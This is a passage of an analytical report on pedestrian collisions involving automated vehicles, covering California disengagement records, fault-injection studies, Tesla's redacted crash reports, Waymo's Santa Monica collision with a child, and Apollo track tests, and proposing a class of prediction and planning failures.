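NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. (The law firm's report had called the October crash the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car.) In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The recall covered only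 what a car does after a collision, so the agency never ruled on whether Cruise's car should have accelerated toward a woman in a crosswalk.

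## Hardware and software faults in road records and fault-injection tests

Investigators reported no broken part or software fault behind the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, but two crashes are too few to show how often malfunction is to blame. Larger bodies of evidence come from companies testing in California, which reported when and why human drivers took over from the software, and from researchers who deliberately introduced faults into simulated cars to see whether the cars would hit anything.

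### California's disengagement records, 2014 to 2016

A disengagement is a switch of control from the software to the human driver during a test. The driver may take over as a precaution, or the car may hand over control because it has detected a problem. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analyses the reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles required from September 2014 to November 2016. The reports cover 12 manufacturers and 144 cars, which drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

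The department set no format, so companies described each event in their own words. The researchers converted the scanned reports to text and built a dictionary of phrases associated with each cause. Their software then assigned each event the cause whose phrases best matched its description. For example, it classified "software module froze" as a fault in the computing system and "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a failure of recognition.

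By this method, machine-learning problems in perception caused about 44% of disengagements, those in planning and control about 20%, and computing-system problems 33.6%. The computing-system problems include sensor and processor trouble as well as crashed or frozen programs, and the paper gives no separate totals for hardware and software.

A third is a large share for malfunction, but the figure comes from a minority of the records. The paper breaks down causes for only five manufacturers, and it sets aside one of them, Tesla, because 98% of its entries gave no usable cause. The table shows the other four.

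| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Waymo | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0% |

These four manufacturers had 1,431 disengagements, or 27% of the total. Computing-system faults made up about a third of the four manufacturers' disengagements, but nearly half of those faults were Volkswagen's. Without Volkswagen, the share falls to 22%.

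Volkswagen's cars may not have been unusually faulty. All its reported disengagements were automatic, so its records contain only problems that the car itself detected. One entry reads "watchdog error", which means that a timer detected that a program had stopped responding. A car can easily detect a frozen program, but it usually takes a human to notice that the car has missed a pedestrian. The mix of causes in the records therefore depends partly on whether the car or a human detected the problems.

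Companies decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and Banerjee and colleagues could not estimate how many failures went unreported. Bosch and GM Cruise listed all their disengagements as planned tests. Volkswagen reported that one driver took nearly four hours to react, a figure the researchers suspect is an error.

Even an accurate cause for a disengagement may be little help in understanding collisions, because there were 127 disengagements for every accident. In one accident, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian at a junction but did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's log listed the reason as either a "recklessly behaving road user" or an incorrect prediction of behaviour. Neither explains why the car did not stop. The planner might have been late or the brakes slow, or the driver might have stepped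 in before the car finished slowing down.

The records are now mainly of historical interest because they describe prototypes with a human driver on board, under the reporting rules of the time. Today's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver.

### Breaking a simulated car on purpose

In fault-injection tests, engineers cause the fault themselves, so they know exactly what it was. They run a driving scenario normally, then repeat it while corrupting a value, delaying a message or flipping a bit (changing a single 0 to a 1 or the reverse). If only the runs with the fault end in a collision, the fault is the likely cause.

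Jha, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois worked with the chip maker NVIDIA to test two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). They started with the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the neural networks. In 2,400 simulated runs of DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen instruction.

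In 1.9% of these runs, the flip changed the car's throttle, brake or steering commands without raising an error. None of those changes endangered anyone. Another 7.35% of flips made the driving software crash or hang. The researchers expected a backup system to handle such failures, but they did not test one.

Next, the team corrupted the outputs of individual software modules. They defined 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to maximum, doubling the distance to an obstacle or deleting a pedestrian from the object list. A random fault lasting a single frame never caused a hazard, but some faults lasting many frames did. In one run, 30 consecutive frames of full throttle left the car too little time to recover.

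Jha and colleagues give several reasons why most faults did no harm. The software recalculates everything many times a second, so new sensor data soon replaces a bad value. Tracking and smoothing also reduce the effect of a single wrong reading. And much of the time, nothing is close enough for the car to hit.

Timing explains most of the rest. If the woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, the car has about a second and a half to spare, so it could fail to detect her for a dozen scans and still stop. If she steps out only 14 metres ahead, barely more than the car's stopping distance, missing her in a single scan means the car hits her at about 6 mph.

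To find the dangerous moments, the team had to search for them. Applying each of the 41 fault types to each of the 2,400 frames in one scenario gives 98,400 possible faults, which would take 615 days to simulate. Instead, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how an error in one part of the software affects the others. For each fault, they used it to estimate the car's safety margin:

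δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. They called a fault critical if it reduced the margin from positive to zero or below.

The search covered three Apollo scenarios and took less than four hours. It found 561 critical faults, and when the team simulated them, 460 caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 95% of these hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. All 460 were associated with 68 of the 7,200 frames. In one scenario, the critical moments came when the software first added a pedestrian to its list and when the car then began to brake. Deleting the pedestrian at the first moment, or accelerating at the second, was enough to cause a hazard.

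About 1 in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios caused a hazard. These counts do not give a failure rate for real cars, because the team chose extreme values and did not estimate how often each fault would occur. The random tests were probably less severe than the targeted ones. At a rate of 1 in 640, about 5,000 random tests should have produced around eight hazards, but they produced none. Many of those tests flipped bits in the chip, and few such errors reach the controls.

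A rough calculation shows how rare a dangerous chip fault could be. Suppose a brief, silent fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, a figure invented for illustration. If 1.9% of such faults change a command and 68 in 7,200 moments are critical, a fault changes a command at a critical moment about once in 56 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five years to reach that total. This fits Jha's view in *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (2021) that random, temporary faults have an almost negligible effect on a vehicle's safety. The calculation does not apply to a permanent fault, which can corrupt every frame until someone replaces the part.

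### Dropped frames and faults in the control software

The Illinois tests ran on desktop computers and workstations. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) instead connected a simulated road to NVIDIA Jetsons, which are smaller computers designed to be built into machines. This setup can reveal timing problems that a pure simulation misses. The paper is mainly about using a language model to write the test scenarios, but it also reports results from tests that engineers prepared by hand.

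In some of these tests, the team delayed camera images until the software had to discard them. The table shows how often a modular driving system completed each manoeuvre as it lost more images.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

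The cameras recorded ten frames a second, so at the highest loss rate the car lost about one frame a second. The loss hardly affected the car when it was following another vehicle, but the car failed to complete nearly half its overtaking attempts. An occasional lost frame is therefore harmless only if the scene changes slowly or the software can fill the gap. This was a research system, and a commercial one may have coped better.

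The team also flipped bits in the perception, planning and control software. Faults in control did the most harm and faults in perception the least. The Illinois results are similar. Of the critical faults, 42% were in the throttle command or the input to the controller that smooths the car's movements, and 15% were in the fused obstacle label. The next image can correct a wrong label before the car reacts to it, but a wrong throttle command acts on the car at once.

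A crash investigator therefore cannot rule out malfunction just because the car's object list is correct. The car could detect a pedestrian correctly and still hit her because of an error at a later stage. However, Yuan and Kurdahi tested no manoeuvres involving pedestrians, so their percentages do not indicate how often that would happen.

### Faults that raise no error

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no warning. The harm depends on which bit changes. For example, the software might store the distance to a pedestrian, 12 metres, as a standard 32-bit number.

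| Bit that flips | Distance the software reads |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 12.000001 m |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 24 m |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | about 200 billion billion m |
| Highest bit of the exponent | almost 0 m |

The first error doesn't matter. A simple check would reject the third as impossible. The last could make the car brake unnecessarily. The false value of 24 metres is the most dangerous because it is an ordinary distance, and a car that needs 13.4 metres to stop would wrongly delay braking.

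*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) proposes keeping the values inside a neural network within set limits. Such limits can catch implausible values but miss errors that look plausible. Any such check must also be fast, since by one estimate the paper cites, a self-driving car must classify each image within 33 milliseconds. The paper distinguishes systematic faults, which come from design defects and which engineers can fix in advance, from transient faults, which the car must handle while driving.

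Error-correcting memory offers some protection by storing extra bits that reveal when a value has changed. Jha and colleagues assumed that the memory and caches had this protection, so they injected faults only into the parts of the chip that calculate and move data. If one of those parts produces a wrong result, the memory will store it without detecting the error.

Real faults in those parts may differ from the ones researchers usually inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. The faults turned some results into zero, infinity or "not a number", and flipped bits in others, usually more than one per result. Since researchers injected only one or a few flipped bits in the driving experiments, they may have missed common kinds of corruption.

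Those other kinds are not necessarily more dangerous, because software can easily check for infinity. A zero is harder to recognise as an error because it can be a legitimate result. If a fault sets a pedestrian's confidence score to zero, the detector discards the pedestrian as a false detection. The study used small test programs, not driving software, so it does not show how often this would happen in a car.

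### Three meanings of "unexplained"

People call a crash unexplained for different reasons, and only one of them points towards malfunction.

Some faults leave little or no trace. A flipped bit may exist for only a few milliseconds before the chip overwrites it. When engineers test the chip the next day, it works normally, and the only evidence is, at most, one strange command in the log.

In other cases, engineers know exactly what happened, but nobody can say why the network produced its output. For example, the log may show that the detector scored a clearly visible woman at 0.1, and the same image may produce the same score every time. This is probably a functional insufficiency, because the computer correctly carried out an inadequate calculation.

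The third possibility is that *the company has withheld the data*. An explanation may already exist, but the public cannot see it.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are unexplained in this last sense. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, a 2020 Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, and the Tesla ended up against a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

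*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes the other crash. Another 2020 Model 3 was stationary on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October when a Ford pickup hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver.

Electrek compared the place, time, vehicle and outcome to link both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. For both, Tesla recorded the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. It redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. Without the version, the public cannot tell whether the system was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

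Neither report establishes a malfunction. The software may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, a known problem with Autopilot that Electrek considers the obvious possible explanation. Such false alarms usually come from weak perception rather than a broken part. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* points out that the drivers could instead have fallen asleep or had a medical emergency, after which the system could have stopped the cars. In that case, the system may have worked as designed, although a design that stops a car in a live lane is dangerous.

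"Verified Engaged" also may not mean that the system was on at impact, because the reporting rule covers any crash in which it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* makes this point about a crash in August 2026, in which the driver might have taken over before the car left the road. The public parts of the Florida and Arizona reports don't show how long either car had been stationary.

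These two redactions are typical of Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that the company has hidden the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* cites another Electrek count of 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, of which 69 are marked as fatal. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, so the totals do not show that its system is more dangerous.

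NHTSA can read the information Tesla redacts from public view, but in many cases it has had to work from the company's own account of the crash. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA studied 446 crashes in detail using onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which save a car's speed and other readings around an impact. For another 510 incidents, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some.

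Electrek argues that the data Tesla has kept secret would explain why the Florida car stopped. The data would probably show whether the driver or the software commanded the stop. If the software did, investigators might still not be able to tell from the data why a neural network responded to an empty lane.

### Evidence for calling a failure a malfunction

To show that a car malfunctioned, investigators need to find the point where it stopped behaving as intended. They need the car's full records, from raw sensor data to brake commands, with timestamps from synchronised clocks. They also need independent measurements of what the car did, such as brake pressure and wheel speed. If the computer commanded hard braking two seconds before impact and the wheels did not slow, the fault occurred after the computer issued the command.

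The computer's health records can also show corrected memory errors, restarted programs, late or missing messages and overheating. A clean record is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because silent faults leave no error in it. Recorded errors also prove little unless they affected the driving software at the relevant time.

Investigators can then feed the recorded sensor data back through the software. They need the exact version the car was running, with the same map, settings and message timing. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash used newer software, so it tested a repair and could not have revealed a fault in the original. The table shows what different results would suggest.

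| Result of replaying the original software | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same failure on every computer | Functional insufficiency or a software bug |
| The failure only on the computer from the crashed car | Permanent hardware fault |
| The failure in some runs but not others | Timing fault, such as two programs finishing in the wrong order |
| No failure, though the car's log contains a wrong value | Temporary hardware fault or a rare timing fault |
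| No failure, and the car's log is incomplete | Undetermined |

If the failure recurs every time, investigators have to compare the software with its specification to tell an insufficient design from a bug.

A fault can exist even if it never appears in replay. If a timing fault appears in one run out of a hundred, 100 replays will miss it 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. It takes about 300 replays to reduce that to 5%. Engineers can also inject the fault they suspect and check whether it reproduces the recorded sequence of errors. A match shows that the fault could have caused the crash, but other faults might produce the same sequence.

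A crash should therefore be classed as residual malfunction only if poor sensing, conflicting signals and memory errors have been ruled out and there is some positive sign of a fault, such as a late message, a wrong value that replay does not reproduce, or a command that the car did not carry out. A car that brakes two seconds after its planner commands it to has malfunctioned, even if a gap in the log prevents anyone from finding out why. If the log is missing or secret and there is no such sign, the cause is undetermined, as it is for the two stationary Teslas.

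## Pedestrians hit or endangered when perception was not the main fault

Some collisions fit none of the four classes, even when every part works and the records are complete. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to appear. If so, perception worked, but it is still unclear why the car was passing a line of waiting vehicles at 17 mph. In track tests of Baidu's Apollo, an older driving system, testers also traced unsafe runs to prediction and planning.

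### The collision in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, drawing on video from a school security camera and the car. The Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street, then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north with no one inside. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

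Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at the stop sign on the corner. At about 8:30 a.m., the girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went to the front of her vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo.

The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the far kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately and, unlike Cruise's car in San Francisco, did not try to pull over by itself. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

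NHTSA opened its own investigation five days later. It says the SUV was double-parked, while the NTSB describes a queue. NHTSA also reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. On either account, a driver had good reason to expect a child in the road. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

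### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the girl. It adds that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". The NTSB has not published an impact speed, so both impact speeds come only from Waymo.

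Waymo does not name the model, but it is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which the company developed to represent a very good human driver. Trent Victor's slides on Waymo's safety research describe this driver as attentive, with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo fitted the driver's response times to data from unimpaired people who were watching the road. Blogshop's *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans* says the company used its older model for Santa Monica, which is consistent with NIEON. But the article is weak support because it also wrongly puts the girl in a crosswalk.

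NIEON is a harder standard to beat than an average driver, who sometimes looks away. The Robot Report describes an earlier test in which Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes, and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Waymo ran that comparison itself too, using its own model and software.

Peer review of the model is also no check on this use of it, since Waymo published the 14 mph figure within days of the crash. The company did not give the response time, distance or braking rate behind it. It is still possible to work out roughly what the figure implies. If a car brakes at a steady 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes

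(7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 m

where 7.60 and 2.68 are the two speeds in metres per second. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 1.3 metres. The modelled human would therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later than the car, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. That is a believable advantage for a computer, and it matters to the person in front of the car, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

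However, Waymo compares the car with a human "in this same situation", which presumably means a human already driving at 17 mph. The comparison covers how quickly a driver responds after the girl appears, but not whether an attentive driver who had noticed the school, the queue and the crossing guard would already have slowed down.

### What a lower speed would have done

The table shows what would have happened if the car had approached at other speeds and begun braking at the same point, 3.6 metres before the impact. The figures are calculated, again assuming steady braking at 7 m/s², and are not findings by either agency.

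| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Result after 3.6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 2.1 m | Stops 1.6 m short |
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 17 mph | 4.1 m | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 5.7 m | Hits her at 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 8.9 m | Hits her at 19 mph |

The dividing line between hitting her and stopping in time is √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, for any braking rate that is steady and the same at every speed. One mile an hour less might have been enough to avoid touching her, but that depends on how exact Waymo's figures are. The result at 12 mph is much more reliable, and may even be pessimistic, because a slower car covers less ground while its software reacts and so starts braking farther from her.

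A slower approach would have helped a human driver just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the modelled driver takes one second to respond. At 17 mph, the driver travels 7.6 metres in that second, then brakes for 1.3 metres before reaching the girl, so she must have appeared 8.9 metres ahead. At 12 mph, the same driver would travel 5.4 metres before braking and 2.1 metres while braking, and would stop 1.5 metres short of her. That is a better result than the Waymo's from 17 mph, even though the driver reacts more slowly.

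Waymo can fairly reply that its car was already driving well below the 25 mph limit of the school zone where the collision happened. If the car had been travelling at 25 mph, it would have hit her at about 19 mph. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

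The published facts don't establish whether the car was over the limit when it left the 15 mph zone. If it started braking 3.6 metres before the impact, it was then about 8.6 metres past the end of the zone. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s². If it held 17 mph for half a second before braking, it would have needed about 1.3 m/s², which is still ordinary driving. If it was within the limit when it left the zone, it then sped up beside a queue of cars outside a school, which is legal but an odd time to accelerate.

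### How fast to pass a place where someone may be hidden

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) argues that because sensors cannot detect road users hidden from view, even a self-driving car with perfect perception cannot guarantee safety around them unless it severely restricts how it drives. It notes that a lidar mounted a foot above the roof of an average saloon is 68 inches from the ground, while the average light pickup truck is 76 inches tall. The lidar could not see over the truck, let alone down to a child behind it.

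The main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic while a queue of vehicles blocks the view. An oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 metres away. If that driver responds quickly, in 0.7 seconds, and brakes at 4 m/s², they can stop in time only from about 17 mph or less. Oncoming traffic is usually faster than that, so the self-driving car cannot be sure of a safe turn.

The same calculation gives a safe speed for a robotaxi passing a queue. If the robotaxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop from about 20 mph for a child who appears 10 metres ahead. At 5 metres the limit is about 12 mph, and at 3 metres it is under 9 mph. A child can step out right in front of the bumper, so any speed above zero leaves some risk.

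Shetty and colleagues use this kind of result to argue against a rule proposed by Mobileye, an Intel-owned developer, that would restrict a car's manoeuvres so that it stays safe against anything that could reasonably be hidden. They think the rule would slow traffic too much in practice, and give the extreme case of a car that never leaves the garage. They prefer to have vehicles and roadside equipment share what they detect. That would be expensive and create security risks, and it would have helped in Santa Monica only if another camera or vehicle had detected the girl and passed on the warning within about a second.

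Their objection is strong for a whole city, where parked vehicles line many of the streets, but much weaker for one street outside a school at drop-off time. Five queuing vehicles take up perhaps 30 metres. Passing them at 12 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds to a robotaxi's trip, plus a little for braking and accelerating. The Waymo had also just dropped someone off at the school, which was better evidence than most cars have that children might be nearby.

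NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The arithmetic suggests that it did not, because a small reduction in speed would have caused little delay and probably prevented the collision. This judgment involves some hindsight, since Waymos pass many queues from which nobody runs. Nobody outside the company knows how much they usually slow down. A software rule that slowed every car near every school would be easy to justify, but Waymo might already have one that did not apply 40 feet past the end of the slower zone.

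In an information request, NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and how often they drive through school zones or drop people off there. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under each question is blank. Austin's school district requested a simpler remedy in response to the school-bus violations, which was to stop rides during drop-off and pick-up hours. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's district asked for the same.

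Both federal investigations still appeared to be open in November 2026. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's on 9 November without reporting an outcome, and Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says the agency was still investigating the collision separately from the school-bus violations. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause. If the NTSB finds that the girl was visible earlier than Waymo says, perception would be partly at fault.

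### Apollo and a hesitating pedestrian

On a test track, engineers can stage the same encounter several times and examine what the software did each time. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with Apollo 3.5, a version from January 2019 and the newest their hardware could run. The results are out of date for Apollo, but the kinds of mistake it made are still useful for classifying failures.

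The team wanted to know whether a simulator could find the situations most worth staging. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then carries on. The pedestrian always walked at 1 m/s. They varied the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

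The researchers described these ranges in Scenic, a programming language for specifying sets of traffic scenes and how likely each one is. A program called VerifAI drew values at random and ran each combination in a detailed digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its sides are only 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian directly ahead had to be within 0.4 metres of the bumper for the run to count as unsafe, while one directly beside the car could be up to 1.55 metres from its side.

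Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe. Plots showed no simple relation between the settings and the danger, and a few tests picked by hand would probably have missed the unsafe combinations of settings. The team chose seven cases to stage on a track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe by a wide margin. They left out another group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

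The test car was a Lincoln saloon with a lidar and three cameras. The pedestrian was a jointed dummy, designed to look like a person to sensors, on a platform that a motor pulled across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand. About eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day to do around 25 runs, which is why the final results cover only 23.

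| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result therefore matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe. The first percentage deserves little weight because it comes from only eight runs of two cases. But based on the simulator's results, picking cases at random would have produced about one unsafe run in fifty, and this method produced five in eight. Since each run takes 10 to 15 minutes, the method saves a lot of time.

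The simulator was much worse at predicting what would happen in any one run. In one case the car stayed 5.85 metres from the simulated pedestrian but came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track. In another, the closest distance over five track runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of these differences came from starting the dummy by hand. But when the team put settings recorded on the track back into the simulator and ran each test five times, the car still took slightly different paths. The simulator always behaves the same way, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

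### What went wrong in the six unsafe runs

The researchers replayed the recordings in Dreamview, a tool that shows what Apollo detected, predicted and planned. They attribute one unsafe run to perception, one to prediction and four to planning, but describe these diagnoses as hypotheses.

The perception failure caused the only collision. The car braked for the dummy, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and then hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the paper gives no reason. Since the car braked at first, the software had probably detected the dummy and then lost it, which would make this a memory conflict or a case of low-confidence sensing.

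In the four planning failures, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. This can happen even when the software has the pedestrian's position right, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car goes first if the planner expects the pedestrian to take more than three seconds to reach the car's path, and a woman is three metres from that path. If the software estimates her speed at 0.9 m/s, it expects her to arrive in 3.3 seconds, so the car goes. On the next scan it estimates 1.1 m/s and 2.7 seconds, so the car yields. Small changes in the estimate can reverse the decision several times a second, and the car edges forward each time the decision is to go.

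Either choice might be safe if the car stuck to it. Designers can make a car that has decided to yield keep yielding until the gap is much longer, say five seconds. But committing a car to going first would be dangerous, because it must still be able to brake if the woman speeds up. A hesitating pedestrian is hard for such a planner to handle because the software's estimate of when she will arrive changes each time she stops or starts.

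In the remaining run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it treated moving forward as safe. People do walk around cars that block their way, but the prediction was a poor reason to move, because driving forward takes away some of the room the pedestrian would need. The dummy kept to its straight line, and its centre came within 2.44 metres of the car's centre, just inside the limit.

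Five of the six unsafe runs therefore had little to do with detecting the pedestrian. The other run did, and it was the only one to end in a collision, but with so few runs that may be chance. A dummy on a motorised platform also cannot jump back from a creeping car or wave it through, so real pedestrians might have avoided some of these close calls and caused others.

### Which failures need a class of their own

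These cases call for a fifth class, *prediction and planning failure*, in which a car has adequate information about a person, or about a place where a person may be hidden, but predicts the person's movements wrongly or chooses an unsafe path or speed. Apollo's four indecisive runs and its wrong prediction belong in this class, as do two failures that fit badly in the others. Uber's software withheld hard braking in Tempe after it had recognised an imminent collision. Cruise's car failed to slow down after the Nissan hit a pedestrian whom the Cruise car was tracking.

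Investigators can test whether perception was the main fault by using the recordings to correct the car's object list, including each person's earlier positions, and rerunning the prediction and planning software. If the car still drives dangerously, better perception would not have saved the person. In the Apollo collision, the car would probably drive safely in the rerun, because the corrected list would include the dummy throughout. Uber's braking rules would still make its car drive dangerously.

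Engineers would need a different version of the test for the Santa Monica collision, because a correct list would not have included the girl until she emerged. They could instead add an imaginary child behind each vehicle in the queue and check whether the planner would choose a speed from which it could stop. If Waymo's account of the detection is right, the collision belongs in the new class, since the car would have had room to stop if it had approached at 12 mph. It would be a mistake to class the collision as low-confidence sensing just because something blocked the view, since engineers would then try to improve a detector that, by Waymo's account, had responded at once.

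Fremont and colleagues list prediction and planning separately, and the repairs differ, since a bad prediction may need more training data and an indecisive planner may need a better rule. But putting both in one class is more practical for assigning crashes, because they depend on each other. For example, whether the pedestrian would have walked around Apollo's car depended partly on whether the car stayed where it was.
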